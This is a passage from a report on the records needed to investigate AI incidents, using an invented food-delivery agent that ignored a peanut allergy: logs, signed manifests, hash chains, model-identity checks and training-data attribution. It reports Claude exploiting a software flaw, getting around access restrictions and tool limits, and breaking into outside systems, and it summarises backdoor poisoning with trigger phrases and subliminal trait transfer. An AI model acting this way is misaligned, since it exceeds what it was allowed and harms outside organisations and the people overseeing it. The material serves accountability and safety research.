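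Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes three other kinds of behaviour. Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used URL-shortening services to get around limits on its tool for fetching pages. Some cases involved US government agencies' websites. Anthropic says that the cases had "minimal real-world impact" and that it notified each agency.

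A company can miss such incidents partly because it has so many logs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes an earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts, which found three cases of Claude breaking into other organisations' systems. The search relied on an AI agent and missed some transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Anthropic found these transcripts in August while preparing material for METR, an outside evaluator, and discovered a fourth break-in, which had happened in January.

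It then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, flagged 9.2 million of them, or about one in fifty. Claude reviewed those and found the four known incidents again, but no others of similar or worse severity.

Anthropic published that result on 9 September, nearly three weeks before it discovered the police tip. Either the search did not cover the tip or it did not class it as comparably serious. That would be understandable, because a polite message in a public form looks very different from a break-in, and a search designed for one kind of harm can easily miss another. Using Claude to review Claude's transcripts is also risky because the reviewer may overlook the same problems as the model that acted.

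A company could make the task easier by focusing on actions that change something outside its own systems, such as purchases, messages and submitted forms. A rule that flagged every form the model submitted to a real website would probably have caught the tip that night. Anthropic has since built tools that blocked all the reported cases in tests, and it has switched off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring works.

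### Records split among several companies

The sample log of the peanut order puts every entry in one place. In practice, the delivery company, the developer and the restaurant would each hold part of the log. An investigator would need to match the parts, which is easiest if the companies attach the same identifier to every entry for the same order.

Ojewale and colleagues suggest that companies unwilling to share their logs exchange signed references to individual entries. A reference can include a few harmless details, such as the model version, and leave out the conversation. The delivery company could then show that an entry in the developer's log belongs to the woman's order without being able to read the rest of the log.

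Kainan and Hershman, of the software company JFrog, propose similar links between agents. Their log format gives each session an identifier and has a field for the identifier of the session that started it. It also distinguishes the model requested from the model that ran. This would help in the peanut case, since the delivery company's software might request the same model name every day while the developer changes the version behind it overnight. Each completed process must also have a named, accountable owner. Kainan and Hershman describe this design but do not report results from using it.

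Shared identifiers do not help if each company assumes that another is keeping the record. The contract between the delivery company and the developer should specify who keeps each part of the log. The delivery company is the natural choice to keep an index of all the parts, because its software coordinates the order. The woman could then quote the number on her order confirmation and find out which company holds each part.

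The division of records changes when the model is open-weight, meaning its developer has published its files and anyone can run them on their own computers.

| Part of the record | Who can hold it if the developer runs the model | Who can hold it if the delivery company runs an open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Profile history and assembly of the prompt | Delivery company | Delivery company |
| Text entering and leaving the model | Developer and delivery company | Delivery company |
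| Reasoning trace | Developer, and delivery company if it receives the trace | Delivery company |
| Allergen page as the agent received it | Delivery company | Delivery company |
| How the developer trained and tested the model | Developer | Developer |

The developer of an open-weight model has no logs of what other people's copies do. It cannot learn that a version has begun to ignore allergies unless somebody reports it, and it cannot produce prompts it never received, even under a court order. Its documentation may still help explain how the model behaves in general.

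The delivery company would therefore have to keep the whole activity log itself, along with the exact model files and the settings it used, including those that control randomness. If it rents computers from a cloud company, that company might also hold some of the logs, and the rental contract should specify who keeps them. The woman would benefit because the company she is most likely to sue would have most of the evidence about her order.

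She would be worse off if the agent that injured her used a model running on a private individual's laptop. The only activity log might then be on that laptop, if the software had made one. The scaffolding's developer can turn logging on by default, but the laptop's owner can turn it off or delete the log.

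## Version hashes and proof that records were not altered

The companies in the peanut case keep the logs that may determine who pays, and either company could edit its logs after hearing from the woman's lawyer. Cryptographic methods can prove, at little expense, which files a company was using and that nobody has changed a record since a given time.

### What a hash, a signature and a timestamp each add

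A hash is a fingerprint of a file that changes if any bit of the file changes. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, produces a 32-byte hash for any file, whether it holds one sentence or all of a model's weights, the billions of numbers set during training. Two files could in principle share a hash, but nobody is publicly known to have found such a pair for SHA-256.

If the log gives a hash for the model that handled the order, an expert can hash the file that the developer hands over and compare the two. The hash cannot replace the file, because nobody can rebuild a model from 32 bytes. A developer that deletes last month's model and keeps only its hash can no longer rerun it.

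A matching hash is weak evidence if the developer also wrote the log, because it could have replaced both the file and the logged hash. A digital signature helps because the developer cannot easily deny having vouched for a file whose hash it signed. The developer computes the signature from the hash and a secret key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key.

The signer can still write any date. To prove the date, the developer sends the hash, but not the file, to an independent timestamping service, which adds the time from its own clock and signs both. The timestamp proves that the file existed by that time, but not that anyone was using it. Under EU law, courts presume that a timestamp from a qualified provider is accurate. Signature methods can weaken with age, so a company that keeps records for ten years should renew its timestamps with newer methods.

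### Why a hash of the weights is not enough

At 3.15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, an xAI employee changed Grok's system prompt, which led the chatbot to post about South Africa unprompted. The company explained the cause nearly two days later and said the change had bypassed its code review, according to Arab News' *Elon Musk's AI company says Grok chatbot focus on South Africa ... was 'unauthorized'* (2025). A system prompt is separate from the model's weights, so a hash of the weights would have been the same before and after the change.

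xAI then began publishing Grok's prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Two months later it blamed another prompt for antisemitic posts by Grok. One line that it quoted from that prompt was missing from the published history, as the programmer Simon Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, pointed out. He described xAI's publishing process as manual and recommended that the list update automatically with each new prompt. A history that somebody has to remember to update is poor evidence of what was running on a particular night.

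A hash of the prompt alone cannot explain every change in a model's behavior. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) reports that Grok stopped naming Elon Musk and Donald Trump as major sources of disinformation although, according to xAI, the prompt had not changed. The Decoder suspects retraining or some other control on the servers. Chance or different search results could also explain the change, and outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right without hashes of the other parts of the system.

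OpenAI's update to GPT-4o in April 2025 changed the weights and made the model excessively flattering. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began the release on Thursday 24 April and finished it on Friday. It changed the system prompt late on Sunday, then spent about 24 hours from Monday restoring the previous version. Within a week, the name "GPT-4o" had referred to the old model, the new model and the new model with a different prompt. A user who knew only the name and the day might not know which version had answered.

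Hashes would have distinguished the versions but not explained the flattery. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial individually, including ones meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have weakened the main training signal that had held flattery in check. To test that, investigators would need the training settings and preferably versions of the model that each lacked one of the changes. A hash can identify such versions only if the developer made and kept them.

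Anthropic's problems in August and September 2025 arose in the equipment and software that ran its models. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) describes three overlapping faults:

- A routing error sent some requests to servers set up for a different length of input. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16 per cent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.
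- A wrong setting on one type of server corrupted the output of three models for between four and nine days.
- A hidden flaw in a compiler, the software that translates code for the hardware, affected Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks.

Some of Claude's replies to English prompts contained Thai or Chinese characters. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025) dates the first fault to 5 August, about a month before the company opened an incident. Anthropic attributed the problems to infrastructure bugs alone, so the hashes of the weights would have matched throughout. According to the company's account, quoted in Willison's *Anthropic: A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), its tests missed the decline in quality partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy controls also kept engineers from reading many of the affected conversations.

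Two people can therefore use identical model files and get answers of different quality, depending on which server handles each request. If one of them is injured, an expert who reruns her request on a server that works properly could wrongly conclude that the product was not at fault. The log has to identify the group of servers that handled the request as well as the model.

### A signed manifest for one deployment

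A manifest is a list of everything that makes up a system at a given time, with a hash or an exact setting for each item. An invented manifest for the food-delivery agent could look like this:

| Item | Invented entry | How a change could matter | Who signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Hash of every model file | The model gives allergies less attention | Developer |
| System prompt | Hash of version 41, with the text saved | An instruction to check allergies disappears | Delivery company |
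| Scaffolding | Hash of the code; length limit for prompts | The software cuts the allergy note | Delivery company |
| Sampling settings | Temperature 0.7 | The model makes unlikely choices more often | Delivery company |
| Numerical precision | 16 bits per number | Rounding alters some answers | Developer |
| Serving software | Versions of the program and compiler; hardware types | A bug corrupts answers from a sound model | Developer |
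| Tool versions | Browser 3.2; ordering tool 5.0; allergen filter 1.8 | The filter searches the wrong text | Delivery company |
| Date | In force from 17 November, 23.40 | Shows which manifest covers an order | Both |

Temperature controls how often a model picks something other than its most likely next word. The model also uses a random seed, a starting number for its random choices. The seed can change with each request, so it belongs in the activity log.

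Neither company knows all the entries in the manifest, so each can sign its own part. The delivery company's part should include the hash of the developer's part, so that nobody can later pair that part with another model. Having the software that releases new versions also write the manifest avoids the gap in xAI's published prompts. Every log entry can then carry the manifest's 32-byte hash. The companies still have to keep the actual prompt, code and model files, because the hashes only identify them.

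Common practice covers parts of this list. In 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released a model-signing tool that hashes each file in a model's folder and signs the list of hashes. Customers can use it to check that a download matches what the publisher released. An AI bill of materials is an inventory of a product's components, such as its models, datasets and software libraries. Two common formats for software inventories, CycloneDX and SPDX, now have fields for AI.

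These tools suit published files better than a service that changes every week. A signature on a model folder does not cover the prompt that a customer adds, and a bill of materials usually describes a release, not the settings in force at a given minute. Ojewale and colleagues note that in many companies this information is scattered across code-release logs, configuration files and email. They want companies to version prompts, search indexes and safety rules too, and to record who changed each one and when. The remaining work is mostly organisational, because a company that can sign a model file can sign a prompt the same way.

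### Hash chains and Merkle trees

The manifest identifies the system, but the log entries need protection as well. Suppose an engineer wants to remove the entry which shows that the scaffolding cut the allergy note. A hash chain makes the removal detectable:

1. The software hashes the first log entry.
2. It joins that hash to the second entry and hashes the two together.
3. It joins the result to the third entry, and continues in this way to the end of the log.

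Each hash depends on everything before it, so changing or removing an early entry changes every later hash. An engineer who controls the whole log could recalculate them all within seconds. The company therefore regularly sends the latest hash to someone outside its control, such as a timestamping service, so that a rewritten log will not match the outsider's copy.

Checking the first entry in a chain of a million requires a hash for every later entry, or about 32 megabytes of data. A Merkle tree reduces this amount by arranging the hashes in pairs.

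If a log has eight entries, the software hashes each entry, then joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, which leaves four hashes. It repeats the step to get two hashes and then one, called the root. The company has the root timestamped.

To prove that entry 3 was in the log, the company supplies the entry and three hashes. The checker works upwards:

1. Hash entry 3 and combine it with the hash of entry 4. This gives the hash for entries 3 and 4.
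2. Combine that with the hash for entries 1 and 2. This gives the hash for entries 1 to 4.
3. Combine that with the hash for entries 5 to 8. The result should equal the timestamped root.

A proof for a log of eight entries needs three hashes because 2³ is 8, and each doubling of the log adds one more. A log of 2²⁰ entries, or 1,048,576, needs 20 hashes, which take up 640 bytes at 32 bytes each. The company can also prove one entry without showing the others, which helps protect trade secrets.

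These methods prove that nobody has altered an entry since the company sent the root to an outsider. If the company sends the root only at midnight, an engineer has almost five hours to rewrite the peanut order before then. Sending a root every minute would cost little more and would leave much less time.

The proof does not make an entry true. If faulty software had recorded that the woman's profile listed no allergies, the tree would preserve that error. The proof also cannot reveal an event that the software never logged. Numbering the orders in sequence would make a missing entry visible, and comparing the delivery company's log with the developer's can also help expose gaps. A dishonest company could keep two logs and show a different root to each investigator, unless it has to publish a single root for everyone.

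A hash also cannot bring back a deleted file. In the Benavides case, a timestamped hash held by the driver could have shown that the crash recording existed when Tesla said it did not have it. The claimants would still have needed the recording itself to learn what the car had detected.

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires automatic logs for high-risk systems but does not say they must reveal tampering. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen et al., 2025) includes tamper-evident logs among its proposed compliance checks. The check comes from an auditors' manual, so a regulator may find it persuasive, but it is not a legal requirement.

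### Checking which model produced an answer

A manifest contains what a company declares about its system, but it is harder to establish whether the declared model wrote a particular answer. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) describes a provider that advertises a large model and serves a smaller one, deliberately or by mistake. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) observes that an outsider usually sees only a fixed interface and has to check afterwards, with no control over the settings or logs.

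This problem affects agents that run on open-weight models. Tests of companies serving the model Kimi K2 found that some companies' versions matched a reference version by only 61 to 72 per cent on rough measures of how the model called tools. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites those results as a reason for better checks.

One way to check whether a service runs the advertised model is to send it many questions and test the answers statistically. *API-TAIL* (2026) scores how surprising each answer would be if the advertised model had written it. Honest providers use different settings, which tend to shift all the scores together, so the method first corrects for any shift across the batch. It then counts the answers that are still very surprising. Too many suggest that another model wrote some of the batch.

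Across 26 endpoints that the researchers classed as honest, the test's highest false-alarm rate was 6.9 per cent. When a substitute model wrote a tenth of 200 answers, the test detected it at least 69 per cent of the time in 13 of 16 settings. In one of the other three, the substitute was the previous release of the same model on its developer's own platform, and the test never detected it, even when the number of answers was doubled.

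A second approach checks saved answers against the model. Token-DiFR, by Karvonen and colleagues, feeds the saved text through a trusted copy of the model with the same random seed. At each step, it compares the token (a word or part of a word) that the provider returned with the one the trusted copy would have chosen. More than 98 per cent of tokens match when the provider is honest. Larger or more frequent differences point to the wrong model or settings. Rerunning the request and checking for identical text does not work, because tiny rounding differences can change the words.

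*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) saves fingerprints as the model writes. Every 32 tokens, it packs the 128 largest values from the model's last internal layer into 258 bytes. Someone with the weights can later run the text through the model and compare the values, allowing for small rounding differences. A 2,000-token answer needs about 16 kilobytes of fingerprints.

Cryptographic proofs offer stronger guarantees but take much longer to produce. Ong and colleagues estimate that a system called zkLLM would need about 23 days to produce the proof for a 2,000-token answer.

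| Method | What the checker needs | Results in tests | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| *API-TAIL* | Weights and 200 new answers | At most 6.9% false alarms; detection varies widely with the substitute | Under $0.16 in service charges; 2 to 8 minutes on one graphics processor |
| Token-DiFR (Karvonen and colleagues) | Weights, saved text and seed | Near-perfect detection of a model cut to 4-bit precision, from 300 tokens | No extra computing for the provider |
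| TOPLOC (Ong and colleagues) | Weights, saved text and fingerprints | No errors in telling different models apart or spotting three altered prompts | 8 bytes and 0.26 milliseconds per token to record |
| zkLLM | A proof made with the answer | No errors if the computation repeats exactly | 986 seconds per token to make a proof; 803 to check it |

The first three methods need the weights, so unless the model is open-weight, the developer would have to cooperate or a court would have to give an expert access.

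TOPLOC also has a loophole: a provider could let a cheaper model write the answer, then run the finished text through the advertised model and save the fingerprints from that run. Karvonen and colleagues explain that such a fingerprint shows only that the advertised model could have processed the text, not that it generated the text. Ong and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and add that slight retraining and minor prompt changes are much harder to detect than a different model.

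The peanut case involves a small change of that kind, an overnight update to the same model. *API-TAIL* also tests a batch of new answers, so it cannot show which version handled a particular past order. A manifest hash in the log, backed by a timestamp, is therefore better evidence of whether the old or the new version acted. The other checks are more useful when a hosting company may have substituted a cheaper model.

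### Why version dates matter in law

Under recital 40 of the European Union's Product Liability Directive, a substantially modified product counts as a new product from the moment of the modification, whether the change comes from an update or from an AI system's continuous learning. That date can decide whether the new rules apply, so a developer might prefer to show that it made a major update before 9 December 2026. It could backdate its own record, but it could not obtain an outside timestamp for a past date.

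The date also affects how long an injured person has to sue. The right to compensation normally expires ten years after the product reaches the market, and a substantial modification starts a new ten-year period. Suppose a company launches an app in January 2027 and substantially modifies it in March 2030. Someone injured by the app in 2038 can claim compensation only if she shows that the 2030 update was substantial, and by then the record of that update will be eight years old.

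A system that learns continuously has no single release date, so its developer would need to save and timestamp copies at regular intervals. A court could then use these copies to narrow down when the system's behaviour changed.

Hashes can date a change but cannot show whether it was substantial. Fixing a spelling mistake in a prompt produces a new hash, just as retraining the model does, so the court still needs the change log and the original risk assessment to tell the two apart. If the delivery company left the weights unchanged but rewrote its system prompt so that the agent also planned meals for people with kidney disease, that could well be a substantial modification, and only the prompt's history would show when it happened.

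## Records of training data and what they can explain

In the peanut case, if the old model would have asked about allergies and the new one did not, the update probably caused the harm. Version records identify the two models but do not explain why they behave differently. The data the developer used for the update may explain part of the difference.

### When training data matters to a claim

Ezell and colleagues describe several ways training data can contribute to an incident. Someone may have poisoned it by planting text that changes how the model behaves. It may contain false statements or represent some groups of people badly. Human feedback, which developers use to steer a model towards replies people prefer, can also cause problems. Users may reward an incorrect reply because it agrees with them, and rewarding a model for refusing dangerous requests can make it refuse harmless ones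 too.

An injured person often does not need to know any of this, because the Product Liability Directive does not require her to show which documents made the product defective. The developer also cannot reduce what it owes her by showing that a stranger poisoned the data. It still has reason to find out, because it needs to repair the model and may be able to recover money from whoever supplied the data.

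Training data matters more directly in some other claims. In a negligence case, a record that the developer skipped its usual filters could help prove carelessness. A copyright owner mainly has to show that the developer copied the work, whether or not the copy affected any particular answer.

Data quality can also be a legal duty. Buscemi and colleagues note that Article 10 of the AI Act requires the data for high-risk systems to be relevant, representative and as free of errors as possible. If a diagnostic tool missed a patient's skin cancer after that rule took effect, the data records might show that nearly all the training photographs were of pale skin. If a court found that this breached a mandatory safety requirement, it would presume that the tool was defective.

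Some harms have causes other than the training data. For example, if the scaffolding cut the allergy note before the prompt reached the model, the training data won't explain the order. Investigators should therefore read the activity log and compare the model versions before examining the training data, which is also far more work.

Suppose those checks point to the update. Suppose also that the developer paid workers to rate the agent's replies and instructed them to prefer replies that complete an order without follow-up questions. After the update, the model stopped asking about allergies.

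### What a provenance record should contain

| Item | What it would hold for the update | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Source | The firm that employed the raters; the chats they rated | Who could have introduced an error |
| Date | Collection date of each chat and rating | Whether the item existed before training |
| Licence or other permission | The users' consent to reuse of their chats | Whether the developer could lawfully use the data |
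| Filters | Each filter's version and what it removed | Whether bad data stayed in or useful data went missing |
| Document hashes | A fingerprint of each chat | Whether an exact text was in the data |
| Mixture weights | The share of training that came from each source | How heavily each source counted |
| Training order | The position of each item, with the random seeds | What a rerun has to repeat |
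| Checkpoints | Copies of the model from before and during the update | Where a rerun can start |
| Feedback instructions | What the raters had to reward | Whether the developer asked for the behaviour |
| Generator of synthetic data | The model version and prompt behind any AI-written chats | Whether a trait came from another model |

The developer also has to keep the text itself, because nobody can retrain a model on hashes or web addresses.

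Developers should record what their filters removed as well as what they let through. If a filter for medical advice also deleted most conversations about allergies, the remaining data would look harmless, and only the list of removals would explain why the model handles allergies badly.

The feedback instructions may be only a few pages long, so they are among the easiest records to keep. In this case they could be the most informative, because they would show that the developer had asked for the behaviour that hurt the woman.

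### Retraining without the suspect data

The most direct way to test whether some data caused a behaviour is to train the model again without that data, keep everything else the same, and compare the two models. This is the but-for test applied to training. Researchers call this leave-one-out retraining when they remove a single document.

In the peanut case, the developer would load the checkpoint from just before the update, repeat the update without the suspect ratings, and give the released and retrained models the woman's prompt a hundred times each. If the released model ordered the noodles without asking 60 times and the retrained one did so 5 times, the ratings very probably caused the difference. If both did so 60 times, the ratings were not a but-for cause, though they might still have been one of two sufficient causes.

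*Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) points out that training twice on the same data can yield different models, because the starting weights and the order of the data are partly random. A difference between two models may therefore have nothing to do with the document left out of one of them. Averaging over many runs deals with this but takes a lot of computation. *LoRIF* (2026) reports a test of 50 training examples on GPT2-small, a tiny model by current standards. The test involved training 51 models for each of 50 random seeds, one on all the data and one without each example, or 2,550 models in total.

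Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, avoid the averaging by asking how one specific model would have turned out without a document. They fix the starting weights, the order of the data and every other random choice, so that only the data varies. Their question suits a court better, since one particular model handled the woman's order. But only a developer that recorded the random seeds and the order of the training data can answer it.

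The cost also depends on the stage of training. Repeating the whole training of a leading model to settle one lawsuit would be far too expensive, but a developer may be able to afford to repeat an overnight update from a saved checkpoint, especially if the suspect data is a whole batch rather than one document in a billion.

Removing a whole kind of training data can show very clearly how much it contributed to a model's abilities. In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on web text and four kinds of arithmetic exercise. They then returned to a checkpoint where the model could solve few of the 200 test problems, and continued training without one kind of exercise at a time. Without the worked examples, the model solved none of the problems. When they instead removed the same amount of randomly chosen data, it solved 148. Without the exercises written as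 computer code, it solved 139, close to the result for random removal.

Retraining is harder to interpret when a model's behaviour affects its later training data. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) examines this problem. Suppose the delivery company retrains its model every week on the orders that users accepted. Without one early batch of ratings, the agent would have suggested different dishes and users would have accepted different orders, changing all the later data. Retraining without that batch but with the recorded later data leaves out this part of the batch's effect.

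### Estimating influence without retraining

Influence functions estimate what leave-one-out retraining would show without actually doing it. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, give the standard formula, here in slightly simplified notation:

I(z, z′) = ∇L(θ, z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(θ, z)

- z is a training document, and z′ is the output under investigation.
- θ stands for the model's weights at the end of training.
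- L is the loss, a number that is high when the model gives a text a low probability.
- ∇L(θ, z) is the gradient, a list with one number per weight. Each number is the rate at which the loss on z changes as that weight changes.
- The raised T means that the two lists are combined by multiplying matching entries and adding the results.
- H, the Hessian, measures how sharply the average training loss curves as the weights change. Multiplying by its inverse, H⁻¹, gives more importance to directions in which the loss is nearly flat, because a small push moves the weights further there.

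A positive score means that removing the document would make the output less likely. If a model has a single weight, the gradient is 3 for the output and 4 for the document, and H is 2, then the score is 3 × ½ × 4 = 6. With 1,000 training documents, removing this one would raise the loss on the output by about 6 ÷ 1,000, or 0.006.

A model with a billion weights has a Hessian with 10¹⁸ entries, so researchers use approximations. The formula also assumes that training ended at a point where the loss could fall no further, which is rarely true of neural networks. To compute the scores, an investigator needs the final weights and the full text of every document being scored. Some methods also need checkpoints and the training order.

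Sindlinger and colleagues tested three approximations. They trained one model on a full training set and another on the same set without any of the sentences that had a certain feature. They then looked at behaviour that only the first model had learned, and checked whether the removed sentences had the highest influence scores. For one grammatical pattern, up to 86 per cent of the ten highest-scoring sentences were ones they had removed. For facts about the world, the best result was 35 per cent on one collection of texts and 26 per cent on Wikipedia. Many of the other high-scoring sentences were related to the fact but did not state it; a sentence might mention Paris but not France, for example. Repeating the reported experiments would take about 730 hours on a graphics processor.

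When they retrained the models without the sentences that supported each fact, accuracy on those facts fell by less than four percentage points. The filters may have missed some of those sentences, but the models could also have learned many of the answers from indirect evidence. A false statement in one document may therefore fail the but-for test because other documents would have had the same effect.

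Repetition also makes it harder to find the documents that taught a model a fact. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model on invented facts, so they knew which documents had taught it each one. When one document stated each fact, a method called TRAK found about 90 per cent of the right documents. When 50 documents did, it found less than 10 per cent. Another method, EK-FAC, fell from 70 to 45 per cent. The methods averaged their scores over every word in a document, which obscured the effect of the few relevant words.

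Yu and colleagues largely fixed this by changing the loss in the formula and counting only the highest-scoring words. The share of correct documents rose by 35 to 72 percentage points across six methods. They also tested the new loss on real facts by removing the top-ranked documents and retraining. Accuracy on the facts fell by 8 per cent when the documents were ranked by the old TRAK scores, and by 40 per cent with the new ones. The main comparison took about 2,400 hours of processor time. Despite the improvement, Yu and colleagues advise caution in real-world settings.

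The most accurate results so far come from Ilyas and Engstrom's method, which calculates how a small change in the weight given to each document would have carried through every step of training. They tested it by fine-tuning a model with two billion parameters and leaving out random sets of 1 per cent of the data. The method's predictions had a correlation of 0.97 with the results of real retraining, while older methods did no better than chance. The calculation needs earlier states of the model, and *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025) describes how to recover them from a small number of saved states by exactly repeating the training between them.

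This accuracy does not yet extend to long training runs. When Lee and colleagues applied the method to the full training of a small model, its predictions had a correlation of only 0.17 to 0.22 with the results of retraining. Over stretches of 100 steps from a saved checkpoint, the correlation was 0.86 to 0.99. This difference is a good reason to keep checkpoints from just before each new source of data enters the training. All these studies used models much smaller than today's leading ones, so the figures may not carry over.

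### Searching for matching text

A simpler approach is to search the training data for the words the model produced. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that does this for OLMo, a family of models whose developer publishes all the training data. The tool finds the longest passages in a reply that also appear word for word in the data, keeps the most unusual ones, and shows up to ten documents for each.

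OLMoTrace can search 3.2 billion documents, containing 4.6 trillion tokens, in about 4.5 seconds per reply because its developers sorted the data into an index in advance. The service runs on one machine with 64 virtual processors and 40 terabytes of fast storage. To build such an index, a developer would have to keep all its training text, but not checkpoints, seeds or the training order.

In an early version, a human expert rated the top document's relevance at 1.9 out of 3 on average. But Liu and colleagues warn against interpreting the documents as causes of the reply. A model could have learned a common phrase from any of a thousand pages.

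The search can also miss the true source if the wording has changed. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. On passages longer than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace scored 29.7 to 45.3 points lower than a rival method on a 100-point measure of how high each method ranked the true source.

Text matching is best suited to copyright claims, where a long identical passage is strong evidence of copying. It would be of little help to the woman in the peanut case, because her complaint is that the agent failed to ask a question, and there is no text to search for.

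### How few documents can change a model

A record that describes only the largest sources could miss a poisoning attack. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then random words. An attack counted as successful if the model wrote gibberish after the trigger but normal text otherwise.

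The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. For a model with 13 billion parameters, the 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training text. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, where the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share of the data.

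The experiment tested a simple behaviour, producing gibberish, and a more complex attack might need more documents. Further training on clean data weakened a similar backdoor. The experiment did not test whether backdoors survive the safety training developers carry out before release.

Even so, the result supports keeping records for each document. An investigator could never find 250 planted pages from an entry such as "web pages, 60 per cent". If the record gives each page's source, date and hash, an investigator who finds one poisoned page can look for others from the same site or week, remove them all and retrain.

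### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Reading the training data may not be enough to find the cause. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported an effect that they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the experiment and repeat it:

1. The researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love an animal, such as cats, and ask it to continue lists of random numbers.
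2. They discard every answer that contains anything except three-digit numbers and separators.
3. They fine-tune a "student" model on the remaining numbers.
4. They ask the student for its favourite animal.

The student sometimes names the teacher's animal, although that animal never appeared in the data. In one of Nief and colleagues' tests, the share of answers that mentioned a wolf rose from 8.9 per cent to 50.4 per cent. The original study found the effect in several OpenAI models and in Qwen2.5-7B, an open-weight model.

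Nief and colleagues also found that the effect is fragile. It depended on LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them. The effect was weak when the addition was very small or very large, and it disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also mostly disappeared when the standing instructions in the test differed from those in training. In the wolf test, removing the instructions cut the share from 50.4 to 12.9 per cent.

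This makes subliminal learning an unlikely explanation for most accidents. But LoRA is common, and an investigator who sees only lists of numbers cannot tell where they came from. The developer should therefore record which model generated any synthetic data. In these experiments the trait came from the teacher's prompt, so the record should include the prompt as well as the model version. That adds perhaps a page of text to each dataset.

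### What the law makes public

The EU requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) calls the form "a common minimal baseline". The form asks developers to identify themselves and the model, give the types and overall size of the data, and list the main sources. A large company that collected pages from the web has to name only the top tenth of domains, ranked by how much it took from each. A small site with 250 poisoned pages would probably not be on the list.

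California's AB 2013 has applied since 1 January 2026. It requires developers of generative AI to publish a "high-level summary" of their datasets that covers twelve topics (Chambers, *Trade Secrets 2026*, 2026). The topics include the sources of the data, when the developer collected it, and whether it contains copyrighted or personal material (Tech Newsday, *Judge rejects xAI bid to block California AI training data transparency law*, 2026). Sokhansanj (2026) calls the law "modest on its face" in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*.

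xAI is nevertheless challenging it, partly on the ground that it forces the company to reveal trade secrets. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continues. The dispute has since reached the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, where the Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) brief argued in July that the public needs more transparency. CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026) expected a ruling before the end of the year.

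Neither summary could prove that particular data caused an injury. Neither has to include document hashes, the training order, checkpoints or the instructions to raters, and nobody could retrain a model from a list of sources. In the peanut case, both summaries could be complete and accurate without mentioning that the raters had to prefer replies with no follow-up questions.

Summaries of training data may still help a claimant make her request for disclosure specific enough for a court to grant. If a summary lists users' conversations, she can ask for the ratings of those conversations instead of "all training data". A copyright owner may gain more, because a summary that names a dataset containing her book is already substantial evidence that the developer used the book.

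### Whether attribution is stable enough for a court

A defendant can object that attribution to training data is too unstable to prove anything. In *f-INE*, Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025) trained a small image model twice on the same pictures of handwritten digits, changing only the order of two pictures. One picture's influence score was high in the first run and much lower in the second. Lee and colleagues found almost no agreement between rankings of individual pieces of text when they changed the random seed or other training settings. Sindlinger and colleagues warn that errors of this kind could lead to "unwarranted blame".

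The objection is convincing against a claim that rests on one document and one score, but weaker against a claim about a whole source, because the effects that Lee and colleagues measured for each kind of exercise repeated across runs. Panda and colleagues also propose a method that takes the randomness into account. It tests whether the results with and without the data differ by more than chance would explain, and it allows for two kinds of error, blaming harmless data and missing harmful data. In their experiments, it reliably found poisoned examples that shifted the opinions in the output of a model with eight billion parameters. A court could weigh such a result like other statistical evidence if the expert states the error rates.

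Records can also rule out causes without influence scores. If the developer stopped collecting data in June, a false web page from October cannot have affected the model's training, although the agent might have read it while handling the order. If a checkpoint saved before training on the suspect ratings already ordered food without asking about allergies, the ratings did not introduce that behaviour. A data supplier can clear itself by showing that the developer never used its files. Ruling out one cause makes the remaining explanations more likely, which can be enough to meet the standard of proof.

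Training records can rule out some possible causes more firmly than others. A missing hash rules out an exact copy of a document but not a reworded one. The subliminal-learning experiments also show that it is risky to dismiss a dataset just because nothing in it mentions the behaviour. Dates and checkpoints do not have these weaknesses, but they depend on a complete record, because the developer cannot rule out a dataset that an engineer added by hand without recording it.

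## Replaying an incident to find its cause

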